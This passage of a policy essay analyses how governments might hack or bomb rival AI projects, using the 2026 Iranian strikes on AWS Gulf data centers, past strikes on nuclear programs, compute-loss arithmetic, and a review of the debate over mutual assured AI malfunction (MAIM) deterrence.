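An attacker usually needs access to a network before it can do any of this, and China has already gained that access elsewhere. In February 2024, American agencies warned that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. They believed the group wanted to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis. A data center that buys its electricity from a compromised utility could lose power, though checkpoints would preserve most of the work and the run could resume when the power came back. The warning isn't evidence that China is inside any AI laboratory's training system.

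AI is making break-ins easier. At the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It measured a further jump in 2026. These tests measure how well a model attacks, and are much weaker evidence of how well it would help defend a network.

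Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage against critical infrastructure. Dean tentatively expects that during 2028 cyberwarfare between the two AI projects will approach a limit that favors defense. Both could be right, since flaws in a power grid take a long time to fix, whereas an AI company can quickly rewrite its own software. The training cluster may therefore end up better protected than the power plant that supplies it.

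In the meantime, having better AI than the other side matters a lot. Dean measures an AI's hacking ability by the longest task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours five top professionals would need. He puts OpenBrain at 400 hours and DeepCent at 100 in August 2027. By December they are at 200,000 and 4,000, so OpenBrain's advantage grows from 4-fold to 50-fold. American sabotage slows DeepCent's research by 10% in August and 40% in December. Chinese sabotage never slows OpenBrain by more than 5%.

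Those percentages rest partly on a January 2025 poll of only ten people, who were guessing about systems that didn't exist. On average, they thought the United States would need AI with about 23 times the hacking horizon of China's to add a month to its lead in three months. If they are roughly right, AI hackers are most useful to the country that is already ahead, which has the least need for sabotage.

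The country that is behind could still rely on insiders. The same group put the chance of finding at least one spy or coerced person among 200 leading researchers at 51% in an American government project and 32% in a Chinese one. An insider can carry harmful code into a disconnected network, however good either side's AI is.

### Would a hidden slowdown deter anyone?

To deter a project, a government has to make its rival expect an attack if the project goes ahead. A hidden attack doesn't do this if the victim blames a software bug or a bad research idea. Albright and his colleagues thought the Iranians were unlikely to have known what was breaking their centrifuges. The confusion led to shutdowns, and some nuclear scientists lost their jobs, but it gave Iran's leaders no reason to fear another attack.

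Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage the other's AI projects, but they also see an advantage in methods that leave few signs. A government could try to do both by making the threat public and keeping each attack secret. Developers would then suspect sabotage whenever a training run failed, and they might blame a rival that had done nothing.

The attacker could also privately tell the victim what it had done. That would make the threat believable but help the victim find and fix the weakness, as Iran did once it knew about Stuxnet. A hidden attack is therefore better for buying time than for deterrence, and the attacker can't count on using the same method twice.

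### Weeks or months

A reasonable estimate is that one successful attack on a well-run project would delay it by two weeks to three months. The delay would be near the low end if the developers noticed the attack quickly and spent most of the lost time on repairs and checking for other intrusions. It would be near the high end if a hidden fault forced them to restart a long run. Many attempts would fail. If an attack had a one-in-three chance of working and delayed the project by six weeks when it did, the expected delay would be about two weeks.

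A sustained campaign could cause a longer delay. A 40% slowdown lasting a year would set the victim back nearly five months, but Dean expects a slowdown that large only from attacks by a country with far better AI. At 5%, his highest estimate for Chinese attacks on OpenBrain, the delay would be less than three weeks a year.

How much a six-week American delay would matter depends on the size of the American lead. In August 2026 the United States was actually about seven months ahead of China on one measure, so the delay would leave it well ahead. In *AI 2027* the lead shrinks to two months by August 2027, and the same delay would bring China almost level.

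All of these figures could be badly wrong, because there is no public record of one government sabotaging another country's frontier training run. That isn't strong evidence that it hasn't happened, since the attacker would have good reason to keep quiet and the developers might have blamed a bug for the lost weeks.

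## Would bombing data centers stop an AI project?

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes in a war that had begun in February. This may have been the first deliberate attack on data centers in wartime. In the AI Futures Project's story about competing AIs, Iran carries out a similar attack in December 2027.

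Amazon's cloud division, AWS, divides each region into at least three zones with their own data centers, so that an accident in one leaves the others running. According to its public log (AWS, 2026), objects struck a data center in one Emirati zone on the afternoon of March 1, local time, and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. Customers who had spread their work across the zones could carry on. About 17 hours later a second zone lost power. AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of only one zone, and with two down the service began to fail for many customers.

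A near miss was enough to damage the building in Bahrain. AWS attributed the damage to a drone strike close by, while Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, attribute it to debris from a downed drone.

On the first day, AWS expected repairs to take hours, and on the second day it expected them to take at least a day. By the end of April it expected them to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status page from MongoDB, a database company whose customers had lost service. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS announced in September that it couldn't restore anything stored only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. In mid-November, more than eight months after the attack, AWS still listed the Emirati region as disrupted in its log.

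The continuing war explains some of this delay. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026), and a second site there was damaged in April. A company has little reason to rush new servers to a place that drones may hit again, so eight months isn't a reliable measure of how long repairs take.

AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption from the strikes as localized, unlike the global outages that software faults have caused at AWS. Banks, payment services and delivery apps in the Gulf lost service, and most AWS customers later restarted in other regions. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude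 on AWS but didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

### The threat to Stargate

In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening a much more important AI site, Stargate UAE. This $30 billion cluster, the first phase of a planned campus near Abu Dhabi, would draw a gigawatt of power. The video included a map of the location, which the builders hadn't made public. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was right and that the site is near an air base with American troops.

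Iran hasn't carried out the threat, but the Emirates seem to be taking it seriously. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the five-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering underground sites, blast-resistant concrete, electronic jamming and missile interceptors. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

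Iranian officials renewed their threats in October. The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and firms that helped AI companies he accused of aiding attacks. According to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), construction had mostly continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf, though insurance costs had risen sharply. So far, the attacks have had more effect on where and how the Gulf builds these projects than on whether it builds them.

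### What an attacker would have to destroy

The Gulf data centers served ordinary cloud customers and stood within range of cheap drones. A leading American or Chinese AI project would be a far harder target. Some analysts want the United States to prepare strikes on Chinese data centers, but those are in a nuclear-armed country with air defenses. China would have to attack from across an ocean or rely on saboteurs to hit most American data centers.

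Data centers have little protection against missiles. AP notes that their guards, fences and cameras are there to stop intruders. Data centers are also easy to find because they are huge and need large supplies of power and water. *AI Sovereignty* compares them to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists.

Spreading compute across many sites gives more protection. One of the largest sites is Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It holds the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. If those are H100-equivalents, the site has about 3% of the world's stock at the start of 2026 and a little over 4% of the American share. Destroying 60% of American compute would then mean wrecking the equivalent of 14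 such sites. The actual number of sites would be higher, since much of the compute is in smaller data centers.

A developer can also carry on at other sites, as most of Amazon's customers did. But the chips training a large model constantly exchange gradients, and long distances slow these exchanges. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran*, a French report on the Emirati plans, explains that the same money then buys less useful computing and training takes longer. So a government that spreads out its chips to protect them accepts somewhat slower progress even if nobody attacks.

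Bombing a data center also wouldn't destroy copies of a model's weights stored elsewhere, and any careful developer keeps copies in several places. After the Gulf strikes, customers with backups in other regions recovered, while those who had stored their data in a single zone lost access to it, apparently for good. The researchers would still know the methods they had developed.

### A model of what a rival could damage

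Clancy and Naugle, of the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, built a qualitative model of how one country could weaken another's AI. In the model, a country's power in AI depends on its computing capacity, which needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Each country tries to increase its own supply of these and reduce its rival's. It could use military force, cyberattacks, economic pressure, diplomacy, or propaganda that encourages local opposition to data centers.

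In the model, growth stops when any one resource runs short, so a country with plenty of chips but too little electricity gains nothing from more chips. An attacker's best target is therefore the resource that is already scarce and takes longest to replace, which may not be the data center. In the United States it could be power equipment, and in China it is more likely to be chips.

The model gives no numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how long an attack would delay anyone. It also measures a country's AI power by its total computing capacity and leaves out improvements in AI efficiency, which makes an attack on chips look more decisive than it would be.

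### An example with numbers

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI speeds up algorithmic research 25-fold in August 2027, and DeepCent's speeds it up 10-fold. Suppose China wanted to bring OpenBrain down to its own pace by destroying chips. Suppose also that research speed varies with compute raised to the power a. If a share f of OpenBrain's chips survives, its speed becomes

25 × f^a

This equals 10 when f^a = 0.4. If a = 1, research speed is proportional to compute, so f is 0.4 and China must destroy 60% of the chips. If a = 0.5, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so f is 0.16 and China must destroy 84%. Both exponents are illustrative, and nobody knows the right value for a project in which AI does most of the research.

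This assumes that OpenBrain gets no help. In the same month of the story, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute, American companies together have 70%, and the White House has a plan to take chips from the other companies and give them to OpenBrain. If China destroyed 60% of OpenBrain's chips, it would have 8% of the world's original stock left. A seizure as large as the planned one would add 30 percentage points, bringing OpenBrain to 38%, almost twice what it had before the attack.

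China would therefore have to attack the other American companies too. Suppose the government gives 90% of all surviving American chips to OpenBrain:

| Exponent a | Share to destroy if OpenBrain gets no help | Share of all American compute to destroy if OpenBrain gets 90% of what survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 95% |

The figures in the last column are probably a little too high, because engineers would need time to adapt other companies' chips and OpenBrain would be slower in the meantime. But they show how quickly a limited strike on one company would become an attack on most of the large data centers in the United States.

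Even a successful attack of this kind wouldn't put China ahead. The two companies would do research at the same speed, so the gap between them would stop growing but wouldn't close. OpenBrain's AI goes from the 25-fold speedup to superintelligence in about four months. At two-fifths of the speed, the same work would take ten months, but new chips would arrive in the meantime, so the delay would be six months at most.

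### How long the damage would last

An attack on data centers destroys old chips and leaves the factories running, whereas the loss of Taiwan would do the reverse. Suppose again that a country's stock normally grows 2.5-fold a year. If an attack destroys a share d of the stock and new chips keep arriving on schedule, then after t years the country has this fraction of the compute it expected:

1 − d / 2.5^t

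| Time since the attack | 60% destroyed | 84% destroyed | 60% destroyed and 95% of new supply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 52% | 33% | 33% |
| 6 months | 62% | 47% | 27% |
| 1 year | 76% | 66% | 19% |
| 2 years | 90% | 87% | 11% |

A country that lost 60% of its chips would return to its pre-attack level in about six months, and one that lost 84% in about eight. These estimates are optimistic for the victim because they assume there would be undamaged buildings and enough electricity for the new chips. The last column shows how much worse the outcome is if the country also loses the factories.

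A researcher posted results on a forum from a much more detailed model of the same question. The model combines Dean's forecast of compute for *AI 2027* with Epoch AI's data on where the chips are and the AI Futures Project's model of software progress. It compares when each country would reach various levels of AI with and without an attack.

Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute made very little difference, for the reason shown in the table. Attacking only the chip factories had a peak effect nearly ten times as large, but only if the attack came early. By the time AI was obviously powerful enough to frighten a government, the rival would already have installed most of the chips it needed. Attacking both at once made the effect fade more slowly. The longest delays came from a campaign that destroyed 90% of the chips at the start and then 90% of the new ones every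 month.

The researcher estimates that bombing data centers would delay an AI project by roughly one to five years overall, and by no more than three years in any version of the attack that came in the last year before superintelligence. An attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, which the researcher thinks would be almost impossible for China and enormously difficult for the United States.

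In one scenario, the government seized other companies' compute and gave the leading company 90% of the surviving chips. The company stopped serving customers and used all the chips for research, which nearly cancelled out a combined attack on data centers and factories. After an attack on the factories alone, the leading company could have more compute than it would have had in peacetime. The calculation about Taiwan gave a similar result for the first year.

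The researcher also assumes that the victim keeps building as fast as before, but concedes that private investors might stop paying for buildings that an enemy could bomb. The Gulf offers some evidence that investors would continue, although the attacks there hit only a few sites and the builders have the backing of rich governments. The model would probably overstate the victim's recovery after a campaign that hit dozens of sites. It covers only compute and leaves out attacks on power supplies.

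The estimate of a one-to-five-year delay is for something close to a war between great powers. A small strike would delay a project much less. Losing one campus the size of Project Rainier would remove about 4% of US compute, which normal growth would replace in two or three weeks. A company that had been using the site for its main training run might lose a couple of months, however.

### What past strikes on nuclear programs achieved

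Governments have bombed rivals' programs before to try to delay them. Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But Israel may have gained little time, because the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and foreign technicians and inspectors would have been watching it.

The attack may even have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had no organized weapons program in 1981 and that the bombing led it to start one in secret. The new program used a different route, uranium enrichment, and employed thousands of people by the time of the 1991 Gulf War. That war and the inspections after it ended the program. Iraq also had other reasons to want a bomb, including its war with Iran through most of the 1980s, so it is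 unclear how much of the effort was a response to Israel.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked a much larger program, Iran's. The American strikes hit enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. It is hard to tell which estimate is more accurate, because Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency soon after the strikes.

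Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, and inspectors couldn't confirm where it was after the attack. In 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned" about an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan that it hadn't been able to inspect since the strikes, according to The New Arab's *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*. By then the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again, eight months after the first strikes. That war had other causes too, but the attackers clearly didn't think the first strikes had solved the nuclear problem.

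It is less clear that the 2025 strikes hardened Iran's resolve. Iran became more secretive, but it may have done so only to protect what was left. Syria, by contrast, doesn't appear to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. It had relied on North Korean help and had few experts of its own, whereas Iraq and Iran had thousands of trained people who could start again.

The United States and China are much more like Iraq and Iran in this respect, and they are far richer. Their engineers could rebuild, and an attack would probably silence domestic critics who wanted a slower pace. Model weights would be a bigger problem for the attacker than Iran's missing uranium, because a developer can make any number of copies and would not have to dig them out of a tunnel.

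A delay of a few months could still matter more in AI than in a nuclear program. An extra six months made little difference to Iran's decades-long effort, but in *AI 2027* six months is longer than the gap between the United States and China. The attacker would also find it harder to measure the delay. Inspectors had visited Iran's declared enrichment plants for years before the bombing, but nobody inspects AI projects. If the victim moved its work into bunkers and stopped publishing, the attacker might not know when the delay had ended.

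## What is mutual assured AI malfunction, and do its conditions hold?

Hacking or bombing a rival's AI project would probably only delay it. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) hope the prospect of such attacks will keep governments from bidding for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the center, answered critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

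### The argument

The first premise is that a country with sole control of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival. If it kept control of the AI, it could develop weapons nobody else could match, and might even neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control, the AI itself could threaten everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the dangerous gap to come from an "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research and development, which also drives the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*. A project only a few months ahead could start a recursion and leave everyone else far behind. Promises to use the result peacefully wouldn't reassure rivals, for the reason Fearon gave about rising states.

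The second premise is that rivals can sabotage such a project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the leading projects need data centers too large and hot to easily hide underground, that security at most AI companies is weak, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money and slow it down.

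If every government knows both things, none has much reason to make an open bid for dominance, because each expects its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished. The logic applies to whichever country is ahead. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article published with the paper, the three imagine China taking the lead and ask how the United States might reasonably respond.

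Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they recommend that governments make the arrangement more stable. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, treats these as separate conclusions. Someone could believe that governments will sabotage one another's AI projects and still think this is a bad way to run the world.

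The claim that MAIM is already in force is hard to reconcile with how AI companies behave. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on what automated AI research could achieve, as evidence that most leading companies are planning for a recursion. Companies that feared sabotage would have good reason to keep such plans quiet. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that nobody has started a recursion yet, so no rival has had to act. In that case, MAIM is a prediction about what governments will do, and its conditions need to be tested separately.

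### The ladder and the stabilizers

The proposed escalation ladder starts with espionage to learn what a rival is building. Covert sabotage comes next, followed by overt cyberattacks, kinetic strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A government that escalates one step at a time gives its rival several chances to back down and learns whether the milder methods are enough.

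Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that a country whose training run is attacked doesn't mistake the attack for the start of a war. They want data centers built far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. Governments would also learn to tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs a chatbot, first through spying and later through inspections, some of them done with the help of AI.

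The paper also proposes treating advanced AI chips somewhat like uranium. Governments would track where chips go, stop smuggling and perhaps require chips to report their location. The main purpose is to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, but tracking would also make it harder to hide an AI project. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China spans a very wide range, which shows how much hardware outsiders can lose track of.

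The last stabilizer is restraint in defense. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because rivals can't deter a project they can't sabotage. Delaney concludes that people who favor MAIM should oppose the highest security level for AI companies. But MAIM also requires companies to keep their model weights away from terrorists, so they would have to aim for about level 3 or 4 on RAND's scale and go no further. This balance may get harder to maintain as AI gives criminals the skills of better-funded attackers.

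### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that seems about to give a rival dominance |
| What the rival would lose | Its cities and much of its population | The project and, on higher rungs, other assets |
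| When the response comes | After the hostile act | Before the rival finishes the project |
| What the responder needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | The ability to find the project and disable it in time |
| What weakens the arrangement | Anything that could prevent retaliation | Hidden, dispersed or well-defended projects |
| What a response means | Deterrence has failed | Deterrence may still be working, as a warning |

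In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from about early 2026, Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts" the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, but MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They say they meant the comparison with MAD as a teaching aid, and that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, like American action against Iran's nuclear program. By the usual definitions MAIM is preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the rival's project is not yet an attack. They defend the term by arguing that a state could treat a bid for total dominance as an act of war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr had argued, in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, that the threat of sabotage is itself the "unilateral and coercive" act.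 The two sides disagree about who the aggressor would be, which a government would also have to decide when choosing how hard to retaliate.

The Iranian example also gives MAIM little support. The threat of attack didn't stop Iran's nuclear program, even though Iran, unlike the United States or China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, writing as researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list seven features that make mutual assured destruction (MAD) work for nuclear weapons. They judge that AI lacks four of them. A nuclear attack unmistakably crosses a red line, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and everyone understands that the other six features hold. They consider the remaining three doubtful for AI. After a nuclear attack the victim can still retaliate, the attack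 will almost certainly hit its target, and the weapons don't launch themselves.

Two of these objections are weaker than they look. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and they are right that a country whose AI project has been wrecked can still sabotage its rival's. They also say the risk of sabotage can deter even if the victim doesn't know who attacked, which is partly true. A company may avoid risky projects because someone might attack them, but a government can't satisfy a rival's demands without knowing which rival is making them. The objections about visibility, red lines and success don't depend on the analogy with nuclear weapons.

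### Can rivals see progress that comes from algorithms?

Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that satellites can find a large data center but can't detect a better algorithm. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers and his center funds it, so the proposal's own author published one of the more damaging criticisms of it.

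Arnold thinks MAIM relies too much on compute, chips and data centers, which are visible. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Senior American officials said R1 had surprised them. R1 is good evidence that spies can miss a company's progress, but it only roughly matched a recent American model, so missing it did the United States little strategic harm.

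The visible signs may also become less useful. One reader of Delaney's essay calculated that if better algorithms keep cutting the cost of training a given model threefold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years. The first country to start a recursion would probably still need an enormous data center, but a later one might hide its project in an ordinary building.

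Arnold worries about two kinds of mistake. A government could miss a real bid for dominance, or it could attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud computing service that had bought a lot of chips. An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to avoid both. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of running a recursion in any given year, and spies raise the alarm in 80% of the years when it is and 10% of the years when it isn't. Over 1,000 years there would be 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so fewer than half of the alarms would be right. For nine in ten to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 1%. Agencies could demand stronger evidence, but they would then miss more real cases.

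Strong evidence of how much a company's AI development has sped up is hard to get. METR's researchers could estimate this only very roughly for Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation, and a foreign agency would have to make the same judgment in secret.

China could also be better informed about American progress than the United States is about China's. Arnold expects American companies to be easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society is more vulnerable to espionage than one where the state can watch people with few restrictions. Either side could spread false information to look less advanced than it is. A spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal some of the methods.

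Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, since a frightened government would misjudge its rival with or without MAIM. They propose inspection as the remedy and argue that governments won't hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage provides.

David Abecassis finds this circular in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). A government is supposed to use the threat to obtain inspections, but it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem only by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented blackmail.

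The reply on motives is reasonable, since governments rarely open their most valuable laboratories to a rival without pressure. But it doesn't explain how the threat would work in the years before inspectors arrive, and AGI may be developed in those years if it comes as early as the AI Futures Project now expects.

### Can they agree on a red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI without human help. Under their proposal, companies could still automate parts of their research.

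But a company can approach this line gradually, through steps each too small to justify a response. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing. Suppose AI doubles the speed of a company's research and the speedup then grows by 15% a month. After 18 months it would reach 25-fold, the level OpenBrain's AI has in August 2027, although no month would have looked very different from the one before.

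Abecassis adds that companies themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and engineers can add abilities after training. A line drawn at the point of danger leaves almost no margin, but drawing it much earlier would also cover much of the ordinary progress that Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep.

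Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a bad enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how bad, and nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Laws influence what people do even when they use vague words like "reasonable". Governments could explain their concerns over time and, if talk failed, use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

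Delaney gives a similar example. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if none ever did. Vague lines deter in such cases. But the pilot or hacker knows he is doing something hostile, while engineers who hand another tenth of their work to an AI think of it as a software upgrade and may not realize that a foreign government is watching for it.

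MAIM's proposers have also been vague about which capabilities would trigger it. In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the host suggested that superintelligence in one dangerous field, such as hacking or biological weapons, would be enough. Hendrycks replied that it would depend, which is a sensible answer but not one a Chinese official could plan around.

Abecassis would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the number of them in one place. Outsiders can measure these more easily, and sabotage would come long before anyone had a decisive lead. But governments would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the inspections they favor could also support earlier thresholds. The two sides therefore partly agree, although they differ on how much AI progress to stop.

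### Would leaders carry out the threat?

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that MAIM requires each government to be confident that another major power takes superintelligence seriously, that this power will escalate to stop a bid for it, and that the escalation will either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea got nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear bomb is a much clearer threat than an AI model.

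As of early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign of these beliefs in either capital. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. By most reports, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the relevant officials don't need much persuading. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and many American national security analysts already understand the stakes. They add that norms can change quickly, noting that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

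Preparing an attack is much easier than ordering one, though, as the American decision to negotiate with North Korea in 1994 showed. The rival can also threaten to answer sabotage with something worse. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They describe an alternative American policy of promising massive retaliation for sabotage, hardening AI projects and hiding their progress. This policy would be risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

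Kinetic strikes raise a further problem for China. Delaney notes that the United States seems to have no way of knowing whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carries a conventional warhead. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in 2026 made strikes on data centers easier to imagine, but Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to prevent superintelligence.

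Leaders would therefore probably carry out only the milder threats. The reader who calculated the falling cost of training estimated about a 95% chance that China would use the lower rungs and about a 20% chance that it would strike directly. But the lower rungs would probably cause delays of only weeks or a few months, while delays of a year or more would take something close to a great-power war. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that a state may start on the lower rungs and escalate, but the target would still have to believe that it would keep escalating.

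### Is there time to act?

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. No government could detect, discuss and sabotage a project that quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time.

*AI 2027* falls at the short end of that range. OpenBrain's AI reaches its 25-fold speedup in August 2027 and superintelligence about four months later. If foreign spies needed two months to be confident of what was happening and their leaders took a month to decide, they would have one month left to act. If a successful cyberattack delayed OpenBrain by six weeks but only one attempt in three worked, the attacker would need to try every two weeks to hold the project still, each time using a weakness that OpenBrain hadn't yet fixed. The attacker would do better to start before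 August, but the evidence would be weaker then.

Abecassis has seen something like this in tabletop exercises, including the one behind *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other, and both keep making progress, but more slowly. He hadn't yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development. He concedes that the sample is limited, and the results of such games partly reflect their designers' assumptions about sabotage.

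A very slow takeoff would instead give governments plenty of time to act but little reason to. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no moment at which one country could dominate the rest. Delaney concludes that MAIM is most likely if takeoff lasts months to years, long enough for China to notice and short enough for the leader to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Mazarr could both be right about the logic but expect different takeoff speeds.

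### Would the threat be enough to stop a project?

Analysts distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the harm from retaliation would outweigh the gains even if it succeeded. Threatening to sabotage only the AI project is deterrence by denial. Abecassis argues that denial has to be nearly certain to work when the potential gains are this large.

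The earlier example of preventive war shows why. The leading country's position was worth 6 units without superintelligence and 9.5 with it, a gain of 3.5. Let K be what it still has to spend to finish the project, and let q be the chance that the project survives sabotage. If the only thing at risk is the project, the leader carries on when

3.5 × q > K

With K at 0.2, the leader stops only if q is below about 6%, so the saboteurs must succeed at least 94% of the time. If they also threaten a punishment worth 1 unit whenever the project fails, the leader carries on when 3.5q > 0.2 + (1 − q), which requires q to be above about 27%. Sabotage then has to work only about 73% of the time. A government whose sabotage is unreliable will therefore be tempted to threaten things other than data centers.

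The RAND critics made the related point that a country loses its project whether it stops the work itself or a rival destroys it through sabotage. Once the country has spent most of the money, K is close to zero, and even a small chance of success makes the project worth continuing.

Leaders may be more cautious than this arithmetic implies. Abecassis allows that a government might refuse to risk a huge investment or an escalating conflict on a 10% chance. Stopping is also more attractive if the rival stops too, and Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would accept limits on its own AI. But a leader who thought the rival was cheating would value stopping at less than 6 and be more inclined to race.

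Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a government that races anyway. Threats aimed at recursion could push it toward safer methods, protecting itself would take money away from research, and its refusal to negotiate would show other countries what it intended. They also don't expect any state to press on in the face of such a response. Their case that MAIM would still be useful is more convincing than their prediction that no state would press on, but slowing a determined rival and learning its intentions is less than the original promise that no power would dare to try.

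### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has put numbers on the argument. He calls his figures his own, so they aren't an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads, and asks about three steps:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
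| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

The chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his definitions, however, the six-month delay comes at the second step, so the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down. In the other 17%, China's attacks succeed but the United States does not back down.

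Delaney's readers disagreed with him in both directions. The reader who expected China to use mild sabotage gave 90% for the first step and 70% for the third, for a total of about 60%, but dropped the requirement of a six-month delay. Using that reader's 20% for direct strikes instead gives about 13%. Another reader doubted that China's leaders would ever be very confident that superintelligence threatened their rule, and thought overconfident Chinese technology executives could always assure them that China was only slightly behind. That reader gave no figure, but a 30% chance for the first step, for example, would lower Delaney's total to about 11%.

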